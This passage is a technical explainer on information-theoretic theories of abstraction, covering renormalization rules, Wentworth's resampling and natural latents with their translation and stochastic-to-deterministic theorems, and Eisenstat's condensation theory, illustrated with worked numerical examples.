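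3. By step 1, they are also independent once H is known.
4. The summaries of the blocks on the left depend only on what is on the left, and likewise on the right. They too are independent given H.

The new law therefore contains no direct interaction between the far left and the far right. The same argument applies to every block, so the range of the interactions doesn't grow. Lenggenhager and colleagues extended the argument to higher dimensions under mild extra assumptions, with a plane of blocks as the barrier.

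The condition is very demanding, because a physicist normally fixes the size of the summary in advance, and then a perfect one usually doesn't exist. In the noisy chain, with two-cell blocks and a buffer of one cell on each side, a block shares 0.56 bits with the environment. A one-bit summary that copies the left cell keeps 0.44 bits, and a majority vote with ties settled at random keeps 0.43. Neither is perfect, but copying the left cell is decimation, which produces a chain with only nearest-neighbour interactions. Full capture is therefore sufficient for a simple law but not necessary.

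The majority vote complicates the law slightly. Its summaries have a correlation of 0.648 between adjacent blocks and 0.415 between blocks two apart. With only nearest-neighbour interactions, the correlation between blocks two apart would be 0.648², or 0.420, so the new law must also contain a weak longer-range interaction.

Lenggenhager and colleagues had no proof for imperfect summaries, so they calculated the effects of every rule of a certain type for a weakly coupled Ising chain. In the physically meaningful cases, where the summary depends strongly on the spins, rules that kept more information produced weaker long-range and many-spin interactions. Decimation was best by both measures.

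They also explained why decimation suits one dimension and the majority vote suits two. In a chain, the two ends of a block border separate environments. A vote of two cells mixes their information about each side, and it has three outcomes, counting ties, which is too many for one bit. In two dimensions, all four spins of a 2×2 block border the same connected environment, and ties are less common. The best summary of a block therefore depends on the shape of its surroundings as well as what the block is made of.

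### The case for keeping short-range information

Bertoni and Renes (2021), in *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information*, argued that to keep couplings short-ranged, the summary should be informative about the buffer. They chose the summary A′ of a block A to maximize the mutual information I(A′;B), where B is the block's immediate boundary, and ignored everything beyond B.

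Their reasoning starts from where new couplings can appear. The block interacts directly only with its boundary. Replacing it therefore can't create a direct interaction between two distant regions, or between the new spin and a distant region, however badly someone chooses the rule. The danger is that it links parts of the boundary that used to affect each other only through the block. For a chain, with boundary cells B_L on the left and B_R on the right, they proved that

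I(B_L;B_R|A′) ≤ I(A;B) − I(A′;B).

The left-hand side is the dependence that remains between the two sides once the summary is known, and it is zero if the step creates no new coupling between them. The right-hand side is the short-range information that the summary loses, so a summary that keeps more of this information puts a tighter limit on the new couplings.

The theorem's limit on new dependence can be far above the actual amount. In the noisy chain, a two-cell block shares 0.86 bits with the cells on either side of it. Copying only the left cell keeps 0.65 bits and loses 0.21, so the limit is 0.21 bits. The actual amount is zero, because the two sides are independent given the left cell.

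The summary A′ carries information about the distant environment E only through the boundary B, so its long-range information, I(A′;E), can never exceed its short-range information, I(A′;B). Bertoni and Renes conclude that the long-range criterion is a relaxed version of theirs and limits new couplings indirectly. They leave open how well it does so.

But Bertoni and Renes also emphasize that the two criteria have different purposes. The long-range criterion is meant to find the variables that matter to large-scale physics, while their short-range criterion is meant to control the growth of couplings. The noise spins show how much these purposes can differ. Suppose again that a noise spin's partner is just outside the block, and that the other spins in the block share less than a bit with the boundary. The short-range criterion would then favour a summary that copies the noise, even though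 discarding the noise would create no new coupling. The criterion may still be good for calculating with a model, but it would be a poor definition of which concepts matter far away, and Bertoni and Renes don't offer it as one.

Lecture notes from LMU Munich describe a related method, based on tensor networks, whose fixed points retain some short-range detail. The notes treat this as a fault because a proper flow "should eliminate all short-range physics". The two positions are compatible if a step keeps the information it needs to avoid creating couplings and later steps remove any remaining short-range detail, but neither criterion guarantees that this will happen.

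The short-range criterion is easier to compute because it involves only a block and its boundary. The best rule under either criterion is deterministic, and there are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 deterministic ways to turn a 2×2 block into one spin. Bertoni and Renes checked them all on the two-dimensional Ising model and found that the best rule changes with temperature, even on one lattice with one kind of interaction. Above about 2.8 times the critical temperature, decimation was best. As the temperature fell toward the critical value, majority votes became best, first with one of the four spins as the tie-breaker and then with ties always going to the same value. Some way below the critical temperature, the best rule gave the new spin the material's prevailing direction unless all four spins pointed the other way.

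### A trivial limit with long-range dependence

The noisy chain flows to independent coin flips, and its correlations die out quickly with distance. *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (Chen, September 2026) uses a model simple enough to renormalize exactly to show that the first fact does not imply the second.

Chen measures dependence by conditional mutual information, I(A;C|B), the number of bits that A adds about C when the region B between them is known. If the parts of a system at equilibrium interact only over short distances, I(A;C|B) is zero once B is wide enough to block every direct interaction between A and C, since B is then a Markov blanket. In other systems it may fall gradually as B gets wider. If it falls exponentially, its decay length is called the Markov length.

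The model has 3ⁿ spins in groups of three. Each group has a majority spin, the majority spins form groups of three with their own majorities, and so on to the top. The members of each group interact, and the strength of the interaction falls by a factor of 3^(1/ν) at each level up, where ν is now a constant that sets the rate of this fall. A group affects the rest of the system only through its majority, so replacing it with its majority loses no information about anything outside. Replacing every lowest-level group this way gives the same model with a third as many spins and the temperature multiplied by 3^(1/ν). Repeating this step therefore sends any temperature above zero to infinity, where all the spins are independent.

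But at every finite temperature above zero, the Markov length is infinite. If the system consists of three equal regions, each with a large number N_B of spins, I(A;C|B) is about N_B^(−2/ν)/(2T²) nats. For ν = 2, T = 1 and 729 spins per region, this is about 0.001 bits. Making the regions nine times wider only divides it by nine.

A flow to a trivial state doesn't rule out long-range dependence, because a fixed point determines where the couplings end up but not how fast they get there. In the noisy chain, each step squares tanh K, so the coupling becomes exponentially small as the distance grows. In Chen's model, each step divides the coupling by a constant and triples the spacing, so the coupling falls only as a power of distance. The dependence in this model still weakens towards zero as the middle region grows.

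Ordinary gases and magnets in equilibrium with short-range interactions can't behave like this. The model's energy includes direct interactions between large distant groups at every level, so a thin strip of spins is not a blanket. Whether the model's state is trivial again depends on what counts as local. Under one definition, two states are equivalent if each can be turned into the other by operations whose range grows more slowly than the system, which makes the model equivalent to coin flips. A stricter definition limits the range to a power of the logarithm of the system's size, and the model is then no longer equivalent to coin flips.

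Chen's second model is a tree in which six spins replace each spin at every stage. The rule randomly picks two values whose product equals the parent spin, then writes each value three times. After many stages this produces a long row of spins, and noise flips each one with probability *p*. Two spins three or more places apart share no information at any noise level. But when the row is very long and the narrow strip between the two outer regions is known, those regions share a full bit if *p* is below about 0.280 and no information if it is above that threshold.

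Suppose three fair bits must contain an even number of 1s. The first bit alone gives no information about the third, but the first two together determine it. If the second bit is in the buffer between the other two, the first contains no information worth keeping by Koch-Janusz and Ringel's criterion, because the criterion averages over the buffer. The buffer filters out local noise, but it can also hide a distant dependence that appears only when the buffer's contents are known.

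The choice of rule also matters in the tree. The natural rule reverses the construction by taking a majority vote in each group of three and multiplying the two results, but this discards information and puts the threshold at about 0.225 instead of 0.280. To lose nothing, a step has to keep the probability that the parent was +1, given all the spins in the block. Like the summary in the telephone theorem, this is a conditional probability for something unobserved. It can take more values as the blocks grow, so the summary that preserves everything about the rest of the tree has no fixed size.

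## Relevance as redundancy: information recoverable from many places

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth proposes that good concepts in general are like a gear's speed, because people can learn the information in many places and use it in many others. Pencils are scattered all over the world, but examining a few is enough to learn that they usually have a graphite core inside wood, which helps with pencils anywhere else.

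This description can cover concepts that have no location, because it doesn't involve a path outwards from a source or a length scale. One reader gave the examples "it is nighttime" and "illegal", which are both useful in a model of the world.

### Redrawing one variable at a time

Wentworth's original definition of redundancy uses a random procedure. It starts with variables X₁, …, Xₙ, their joint distribution, and a current value for each. We then repeat two steps:

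1. Pick one variable at random and discard its value.
2. Draw a new value for it from its distribution given the current values of all the others.

The redundant information is whatever the values still reveal about the starting state after a very large number of repetitions.

Suppose the variables are the genomes of many people, and we discard one genome and draw a new one based on the others. At every position where the others all agree, we can infer what the old genome had, so the new one matches it. Where 10% of the others have a mutation, the new genome has it with a probability of about 10%, and we lose the information about whether the old one did. Similarly, if we redraw a patch of a gear based on the rest of the gear, the new patch keeps the speed but loses the vibrations.

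Statisticians use essentially the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. Chan, Lang and Jenner explain in *Natural Abstractions* that statisticians want the sampler to lose information about its starting state quickly, while Wentworth is interested in the information it loses slowly.

A coin and a perfect record of how it landed can each be restored from the other indefinitely. If the record has a 10% chance of error, each redraw multiplies the correlation with the original value by 0.8, so ten redraws leave 0.008 bits, the same as ten steps along the noisy chain. Information lasts indefinitely only if no redraw loses any of it, which requires a deterministic constraint like those in the telephone theorem. A finite system in which every combination of values is possible has no such constraint, so repeated redraws eventually erase all information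 about its original state.

Wentworth therefore considers infinitely many variables, but then the result depends on whether the number of variables or the number of redraws goes to infinity first. Suppose we have N measurements of a stick, each with an error of σ, and we alternately redraw the length given the measurements and the measurements given the length. After T rounds, the average measurement has drifted by about σ√(2T/N). This is 0.014σ for a million measurements after a hundred rounds, but 141σ for a hundred measurements after a million rounds, by which point the original length is lost. Wentworth left this problem for a mathematician to clean up, and in practice he counts information as conserved if it is lost slowly enough. The 50 cells that copy one hidden bit easily meet that standard, since their majority reverses less than once in a trillion redraws on average.

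One reader doubted that the limit would give a small summary. If the number of variables is finite, no information survives, and if it is infinite, the surviving information may be infinite too. The reader also pointed out that each redraw uses somebody's probability distribution, so the result may depend on the observer. Finally, the reader noted that a list of pencils already treats each pencil as an object before the procedure begins.

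### One summary for every sequence of blankets

The main appeal of the resampling definition was that a single summary F would work for every sequence of Markov blankets. By the telephone theorem, information that crosses many blankets must be computable from each blanket alone. If we resample a variable in one blanket, the others still hold that information, and the new value has to agree with them. Resampling therefore conserves the information, however we choose the blankets. Wentworth concluded that, given F, the remaining mutual information between two parts falls to zero as the number of blankets between them grows.

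Wentworth's argument also required that resampling preserve locality. If each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours, this should still be true after we condition on F, so that the old blankets are still blankets. He later withdrew his proof of this. The published sketch relied on the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which normally requires every combination of values to have a nonzero probability. That condition fails when there is a conserved quantity, because some combinations are then impossible.

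A row of five clocks shows how locality can fail. The middle clock has a 12-hour dial, and the two on each side have 24-hour dials. Each clock shows a whole hour. Neighbouring clocks always agree to within an hour, ignoring a.m. and p.m. in comparisons with the middle clock, and all arrangements that satisfy this condition are equally likely. If the middle clock shows three, the pair on each side may show about 3:00 or about 15:00, independently of the other pair. The middle clock is therefore a blanket between the two pairs.

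Now we redraw one clock at a time. Its neighbours limit each move to at most two hours. All five clocks can drift around the dial together, but the two pairs can never switch between roughly agreeing and being about twelve hours apart, so resampling conserves whether they agree. If we know that they agree and that the middle clock shows three, we can tell from the left pair whether the right pair shows 3:00 or 15:00. Conditioning on the conserved quantity therefore creates a dependence across the blanket.

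Wentworth's *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) provided a different foundation by treating the starting state X⁰ of the same resampling procedure as a latent variable. Suppose we draw X⁰ from the system's distribution and run T rounds. In each round we redraw a set of non-neighbouring variables given the current values of their neighbours. The final state X has the same distribution as X⁰, so we can model any state of the system as having arisen this way. The theorem is that any two sets of variables at least 2T steps apart in the network are exactly independent given X⁰.

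The proof is short. A redraw uses only neighbouring values, so the effect of a random draw spreads at most one step per round. The final value of a variable therefore depends only on X⁰ and on draws made less than T steps away. Two regions 2T apart have no draws in common, so they are independent given X⁰.

This result holds without an infinite limit or an approximation. However, X⁰ is as detailed as the system itself, and much of it is useless for predicting X. More rounds erase more of the useless detail, but they also increase the distance at which the theorem applies. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could recover X⁰, or the useful part of it, from many different places.

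### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell define redundancy without a sampler or a network. They divide the observable world into at least two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural over these parts if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁,X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ), so the parts are independent once Λ is known.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, so each part alone determines Λ.

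The approximate version allows an error, measured in bits. Mediation holds to within ε_med if I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε_med, and redundancy holds to within ε_red if H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both at most ε_red. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* likewise calls a variable "approximately determined" when it has almost no entropy left. If H(Λ|X₁) is small, the best guess at Λ from X₁ is rarely wrong, because its chance of error is at most H(Λ|X₁)/2, with the entropy in bits.

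Λ must contain enough information to satisfy mediation, but not so much that it violates redundancy. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph, but it doesn't mediate between them, because the line of the frame also continues from one patch into the next. The bias of a die mediates between two single rolls, but neither roll reveals the bias. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium, Wentworth and Lorell's standard example, approximately meets both conditions when the parts are large chunks of gas that are not too close together.

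Many distributions have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if we can sort the table of joint probabilities into blocks that share no rows or columns, with X₁ and X₂ independent inside each block. The natural latent is then the label of the block. As with the telephone theorem, this summary need not be small, and for two perfect copies of a long book it is the whole text.

Partial information decomposition, an older approach to redundancy, divides the information that two sources have about a target into a part that both sources have, a part that only one of them has, and a "synergistic" part that is available only from the two together. For example, if three fair bits must contain an even number of 1s, the first two have only synergistic information about the third. Researchers listed properties that a measure of redundancy should have, then proved that no measure can have them all,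 and many rival measures followed. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he does not find this approach useful because he was interested in the limit of many variables, while the approach deals with small systems, where he doesn't expect any definition to have the properties he wants. Natural latents can be defined for as few as two parts, but they avoid the problem because a natural latent is a variable that each part determines, not a count of the redundant bits.

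### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if a latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and a second latent R is redundant across them, then M determines R.

In the exact case, once we fix the value of M, the estimates f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent, yet they always agree because both equal R. Two independent variables can always agree only if both are constant, so M determines R.

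The approximate version follows from standard rules for entropy:

1. By the definition of mutual information, H(R|M) = I(R;X₁|M) + H(R|M,X₁).
2. Extra knowledge can't increase uncertainty on average, so H(R|M,X₁) ≤ H(R|X₁).
3. Adding X₂ to R can't reduce its information about X₁, so I(R;X₁|M) ≤ I(X₂;X₁|M) + I(R;X₁|M,X₂).
4. The last term is at most H(R|M,X₂), which is at most H(R|X₂).

Together these give

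H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

A natural latent Λ is both a mediator and redundant, so this theorem applies to it in either role. Because Λ is redundant, every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. Because Λ is also a mediator, it determines every other redundant latent, which makes it the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents Λ and Λ′ therefore determine each other, so they differ only by relabelling. In the approximate case, each has little entropy given the other.

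Uniqueness answers Chan, Lang and Jenner's worry about a mind that tracks only a weighted sum of a gear's speed and temperature. The sum is redundant because every patch of the gear reveals it. But many combinations of speed and temperature give the same sum, so two patches still carry information about each other when the sum is known. This is true for any choice of weights. Only the pair of values mediates between the patches, meaning that once both values are known, the patches carry no further information about each other.

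Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that minds will often converge on natural latents. A system that can pass only a little information between parts of its model should favour the smallest mediator, and one that must cope with losing any one input should favour redundant information. These pressures are plausible, but the theorem does not prove that a learning system will respond to them.

### Translation between Alice and Bob

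Two people can make identical predictions with very different concepts. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the observables X₁ and X₂. Alice explains the dependence between the observables with a latent Λᴬ, and Bob explains it with a latent Λᴮ, both of which are mediators. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses.

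She has this guarantee if and only if Λᴬ is natural. A natural latent is enough because every mediator determines it. To see why redundancy is necessary, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This is allowed because once X₁ is known, it no longer varies, so it is independent of X₂. For the guarantee to cover this case, X₁ must determine Alice's latent. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

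The guarantee runs in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain any amount of detail that Alice can't recover from hers. It also applies only if Bob's latent explains the dependence between the parts. If it leaves 0.1 bits unexplained, the bound on Alice's remaining uncertainty rises by 0.1 bits. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, which is a substantial assumption.

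The theorem also doesn't tell Alice how to translate. If Bob stores X₁ in a scrambled form that is very hard to reverse, her latent is still a function of his, but she may never be able to compute it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that speakers would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, over which parts of the world. They hope that scientists could use the result to choose concepts that will survive a change of theory, and that people could use it to read an AI's goals if the AI's concepts meet the conditions.

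### The toy systems and a biased coin

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. Let R be the median of the first batch. The second batch usually has the same median, except when the bias is close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R.

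The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero, and the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This bound counts the redundancy error twice, although the first batch determines its own median exactly. Counting the two errors separately gives 0.058 bits, and the actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits. However, the median is not a natural latent, because the two batches share about 3.9 bits and the median can hold only one bit of that.

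The hidden bit shared by the two 25-cell blocks is a much better case, because it is very nearly an exact natural latent. It mediates exactly, and because a block's majority vote is almost never wrong, each block alone leaves less than a millionth of a bit of uncertainty about it. Anything else that makes the blocks independent must determine the hidden bit to within two millionths of a bit.

| Parts | Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Larger redundancy error (bits) |
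|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks of 25 cells | Hidden bit | 0 | 0.0000009 |
| One cell from each block | Hidden bit | 0 | 0.47 |
| Neighbouring cells in the noisy chain | Copy of the left cell | 0 | 0.47 |
| Neighbouring cells in the noisy chain | Constant | 0.53 | 0 |
| Cells ten steps apart in the noisy chain | Constant | 0.008 | 0 |

Two neighbouring cells of the noisy chain have no good natural latent. A cell has only two values, so anything nontrivial we compute from one cell is a relabelling of it, and the other cell leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. A constant is perfectly redundant but explains none of the 0.53 bits that the neighbours share. Cells ten steps apart share so little information that a constant is a good natural latent for them.

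The second row of the table shows how much the grouping of cells matters, since the hidden bit is hard to recover from one cell but easy to recover from 25. For the same reason, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 instead of 1,000 separate parts. Their error bounds also get worse as the number of parts grows.

### Errors for quantities that vary continuously

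Temperatures and lengths behave differently from a hidden bit. Suppose two people who know almost nothing about a stick's length each measure it, with an independent error of σ. The exact length mediates between the measurements, but neither measurement fully determines it, so the redundancy error is infinite.

Rounding the length helps. With steps of 5σ, each measurement leaves about half a bit of uncertainty about the rounded value (the redundancy error), mostly because the true length may be near a boundary between two steps. Given the rounded value, the measurements still share nearly half a bit (the mediation error). With steps of 10σ, the redundancy errors fall to about 0.26 bits each, but the mediation error rises to about 1.1 bits.

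Better instruments don't reduce these errors. If σ is ten times smaller and we make the steps ten times smaller too, the errors in bits stay the same, but the latent captures more information. If the possible lengths cover a range of a million σ, the two measurements share about 17 bits, so an error of half a bit is relatively small. The same scaling applies to the temperature of two equal chunks of gas or the bias of a coin. These are good natural latents relative to how much the parts share, but their errors do not approach zero as the parts get larger.

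### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell first used a weaker version of redundancy. A stochastic natural latent has to satisfy

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε, I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε and I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε.

Under this definition, knowing one part may still leave Λ uncertain, as long as the other part would add little information about it. The exact length of the stick has errors of half a bit, half a bit and zero, with no need for rounding. The stricter kind, in which each part determines Λ, is called a deterministic natural latent.

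The weaker conditions allow Λ to contain irrelevant noise. A stochastic natural latent with an unrelated coin flip attached still satisfies all three conditions, but another agent's latent can't determine the result of the flip. The translation results in an earlier paper therefore needed what Wentworth and Lorell call an "ugly and confusing caveat", and in 2025 they switched to deterministic latents. They worried that these might be too rare, so they wanted to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists whose error is larger by at most a constant factor.

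In August 2025 they announced a proof with a constant of 9, which depended on a theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). The proof replaced Λ with a new latent drawn from P(Λ|X₂). The new latent depends on X₁ only through X₂, so it satisfies one redundancy condition exactly. The theorem was supposed to limit how much the replacement increased the error in the other condition.

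In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe finding a fatal flaw in the proof after working through it for about twenty hours. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that the error from the flawed step can grow without limit. The translation theorem was unaffected because it assumes a deterministic latent, but it was again unclear how often such latents exist.

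The counterexamples refuted one step, but the conjecture could still be true. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for the pair of variables with the largest gap between the two kinds of latent. For two-valued variables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. For three-valued variables, the largest ratios they trusted were around 1.79.

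They also noted that a constant latent, or a copy of one variable, is always available. The best of these has an error of at most

min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)],

which is 0.47 bits for neighbouring cells of the noisy chain. This can't prove the conjecture alone, as a reader showed with two strings of 2*k* random bits whose first *k* bits are identical and whose other bits are independent. All three quantities equal *k*, so the bound can be as large as we like, but the shared bits are an exact natural latent.

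Lorell proved the conjecture for two variables in 2026, after about a month of work with large language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Others soon reduced the constant to 96, and one of them proved a version for any number of variables, with a bound that depends on that number. For two variables, the smallest constant that works is between 1.948 and 96.

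The theorem has to add the three errors together because no constant factor can bound the redundancy errors alone if the mediation error must not rise. Suppose a latent for two neighbouring cells reveals the left cell 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. Its larger redundancy error is only 0.0047 bits, and its mediation error is slightly lower than that of a constant latent. A deterministic latent with a mediation error at least as low can't be constant, so its redundancy errors must total at least 0.47 bits, which is 100 times as large. If the original latent reveals the cell less often, this ratio grows without limit.

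A factor of 96 is still too large for many practical purposes. A constant or copied latent is always available, so the theorem is informative only when the total stochastic error is less than about a hundredth of the error of those trivial choices. The numerical results suggest that a much better bound is true, but the current proof is so complicated that Lorell chose not to write it out in prose.

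### Choosing parts instead of a distance

The definition of a natural latent does not involve distance. X₁ and X₂ can be two chunks of gas, two batches of coin flips, or the states of one system at two different times. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture them as separated in space or time, but the theorems require only that they be independent given the latent.

Distance still matters for choosing the parts of a gear, because two patches are independent given the gear's speed only if they are too far apart to share vibrations. Here, distance helps someone find parts for which a simple latent variable works, but it does not define what is relevant.

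A poor choice of parts can make noise look like a concept. For example, X₁ might contain one of Koch-Janusz and Ringel's noise spins and X₂ its partner. If the two spins always agree, their shared value is fully redundant, so any natural latent must include it alongside the large-scale field.

Adding a third part that contains neither noise spin removes the noise from the redundant information, since the third part doesn't reveal it. But the first two parts are still dependent unless we know the noise, so a mediator has to include it. So no single latent can be both redundant across all three parts and a mediator between them, even if all three reveal the field perfectly. Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles this by using separate latents for information that is relevant to different sets of observations.

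## Condensation: concepts sorted by the observations they bear on

A natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell define it, is a single variable that contains everything the parts of a system share and can be learned from any one part. People usually divide what they know more finely. Someone looking down a street may know that it is dusk, that a bus is blocking the left lane, and that one of the bus's windows is broken. The first fact bears on everything in view, the second on half the street, and the third on a small patch of the bus. A variable containing all three couldn't be learned from most of the street. A variable containing only the fact that it is dusk wouldn't explain why patches of the bus resemble each other.

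Sam Eisenstat's 2025 paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts* gives each such fact its own latent variable and labels it with the set of observations it contributes to. In this theory, a latent is relevant to exactly those observations, a relation that Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, compares to a library's card catalogue. A latent either contributes to an observation or doesn't, so relevance does not depend on how near the two are.

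### The cost of answering a question

Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions at once. Each notebook behind the desk has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The theory counts the amount of text the clerk fetches, but not the work of deriving answers from it. A notebook on differential equations, tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, reduces the amount fetched whenever a visitor asks about both subjects.

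Ordinary compression instead aims to make the whole record short. Suppose sunny, cloudy and rainy days are equally common. The best code that records each day separately in 0s and 1s uses 1.67 bits a day on average. Five days have 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences, which fit into eight bits, or 1.6 bits a day. But then anyone who wants to know Wednesday's weather has to decode all eight bits. Condensation tries to preserve what Demski calls "local relevance", meaning that a typical question can be answered from a small piece of the record.

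In the formal version, the questions are variables X₁, …, Xₙ. Eisenstat calls them "given" variables because they need not be directly observable. For every non-empty set S of them there is one latent Y_S, which contributes to exactly the variables in S. Most of these latents are usually constant and can be ignored. The only firm requirement is that each given variable can be reconstructed exactly from the latents that contribute to it. A latent that contributes to every variable is at the top of the system. Latents that contribute to only one variable are at the bottom, and they hold the detail specific to that variable.

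A query is a set A of observations. Its conditioned score is

score(A) = Σ H(Y_S | all Y_T whose label T strictly contains S),

where the sum runs over every S that overlaps A. Each latent therefore counts only for what it adds to the latents with wider labels. This discount is fair because any query that retrieves Y_S also retrieves those wider latents. Eisenstat's simple score leaves out the discount and adds up the plain entropies.

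The conditioned score can never be lower than H(X_A), the joint entropy of the observations in the query:

1. The retrieved latents reconstruct X_A, so their joint entropy is at least H(X_A).
2. Their joint entropy is also the sum of what each one adds to all those before it, if we take the widest labels first. The score conditions each latent on only some of the earlier ones, so it is at least as large as this sum.

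Any excess over the bound comes from detail in the retrieved latents that the observations in A don't reveal, or from dependence among those latents that the wider latents don't account for.

### Three parts with a field and some noise

The noise spins that were a problem for natural latents are a good test of condensation. Suppose three parts of a magnet, X₁, X₂ and X₃, all reveal the same bit about the large-scale field. X₁ and X₂ also share one bit of noise, and each part has one private bit. All these bits are fair and independent, so X₁ and X₂ have three bits each and X₃ has two.

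The table gives the conditioned score, in bits, for several ways of filing this information.

| Filing | X₁ | X₃ | X₁ and X₂ | X₁ and X₃ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (joint entropy) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Each part stored whole | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Everything in one top latent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Field {1,2,3}, noise {1,2}, private bits separate | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
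| The same, but noise labelled {1,2,3} | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| The same, but field labelled {1,2} and X₃ stored whole | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Only the fourth row meets the bound everywhere. Storing the parts whole duplicates the field and the noise, but the duplication shows only when a query covers several parts. If a label is too wide, some queries retrieve irrelevant information, and if it is too narrow, the same bit has to be stored twice. The score therefore depends on where a concept applies as well as what it contains.

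### Thirty-six points in four clusters

A published example uses 36 points in a plane that fall into four clusters, which form two groups of nearby clusters. All four clusters have roughly the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. Three models can describe the same distribution of points but organize it very differently.

An autoregressive model generates the points in order, each based on all the earlier ones. Its score is perfect for the first point and for any unbroken run that starts there. But answering a question about the last point alone requires retrieving the variables for all 36 points, so the score is the entropy of the entire dataset.

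The second model draws one long random vector and passes it through a neural network that outputs all the points at once. Generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, two common kinds of image generator, work this way. Because the vector contributes to every point, a question about one point requires the whole vector, as does a question about all of them, so the model scores well only on the full set.

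The third model is a hierarchy with one variable for the common shape, two for the centres of the groups, four for the centres of the clusters, and a private variable for each point's scatter. A question about any single point now needs four variables, one from each level. This is much better for most queries but still imperfect, because a point indicates its cluster's centre only roughly. One point also gives almost no information about the clusters' shape if its cluster's centre is unknown, which can add as much as log₂ 3 (1.58) bits to the excess. More points from the same cluster reduce both kinds of uncertainty.

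The same problem is easy to calculate for the hidden bit that 50 cells copy with 10% errors. If we file the hidden bit at the top and each cell's copying error at the bottom, at 0.47 bits per error, a question about one cell requires reading 1.47 bits, although the cell itself has only one. Two cells require 1.94 bits, slightly less than the two bits needed to store them separately, and 25 cells require 12.7 bits instead of 25. Which filing is better depends on how many cells people ask about together. When a perfect condensation exists, one filing is best for every query, so nobody needs to estimate how often each query will come up. Otherwise, that estimate can affect which concepts look best.

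### When two people must agree

A condensation is perfect if its conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every query. This happens exactly when neither source of excess is present:

- each observation alone determines every latent that contributes to it;
- the latents form a causal graph in which arrows run only from wider labels to narrower ones inside them, with no other dependence.

Suppose two people condense the same observations perfectly, one with latents Y and the other with latents Z. Eisenstat proved that for any set S, the Y latents whose labels contain S jointly determine the Z latents whose labels contain S, and vice versa.

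The argument uses the fact that a mediator determines every redundant latent. For S = {1,2}, either X₁ or X₂ alone determines the first person's bundle, so that bundle is redundant. The second person can reconstruct each of X₁ and X₂ from the Z latents that contribute to it. The latents contributing to X₁ and those contributing to X₂ are independent given the ones they share, which are exactly the second person's bundle. The second person's bundle is therefore a mediator, so it determines the first person's. For larger sets, we repeat the argument one observation at a time.

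The theorem matches bundles of latents rather than individual latents. In the magnet example, one person might file the noise bit under {1,2}, while another files there whether the noise bit agrees with the field. Both filings are perfect, but neither latent determines the other without the field. Eisenstat's theory defines the concept as the latent together with everything above it, and by that definition the two people share the concept.

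They must also start from the same list of observations. According to Demski's review, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and wants to explain agreement between agents without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world. The mathematics doesn't reflect this difference very well, because it gives conditions under which a fixed list of observations has a correct set of latents, up to relabelling.

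### What survives approximation

Real latents are rarely recoverable from one observation. The approximate theorem therefore allows groups of observations to do the work. Choose *k* groups, each of which leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about one of the first person's concepts. Then keep only those of the second person's latents that contribute to at least one observation in every group. If their system has at most δ bits of unexplained dependence at each step of the argument, the latents we kept leave at most

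*k*ε + (*k* − 1)δ

bits of uncertainty about the concept. With three groups, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.4 bits. More groups usually narrow the set of latents we keep but add to the error. That set can be larger than the concept's exact counterpart, because some of the information may have leaked into neighbouring concepts.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat proposes conditions that make this bound useful, under the name "almost perfect condensation". They limit the number of latents, require that any large enough sample of the observations a latent contributes to nearly determine it, and keep unexplained dependence small. A further condition, well-separatedness, requires the labels of different latents to differ by enough observations. Eisenstat describes what should follow, without giving a full proof:

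- if both people's systems are well separated, their latents match one to one;
- if only one system is, we can sort the other's latents into sets that match its latents one to one;
- if neither is, a small set of latents in each system still determines any given latent in the other.

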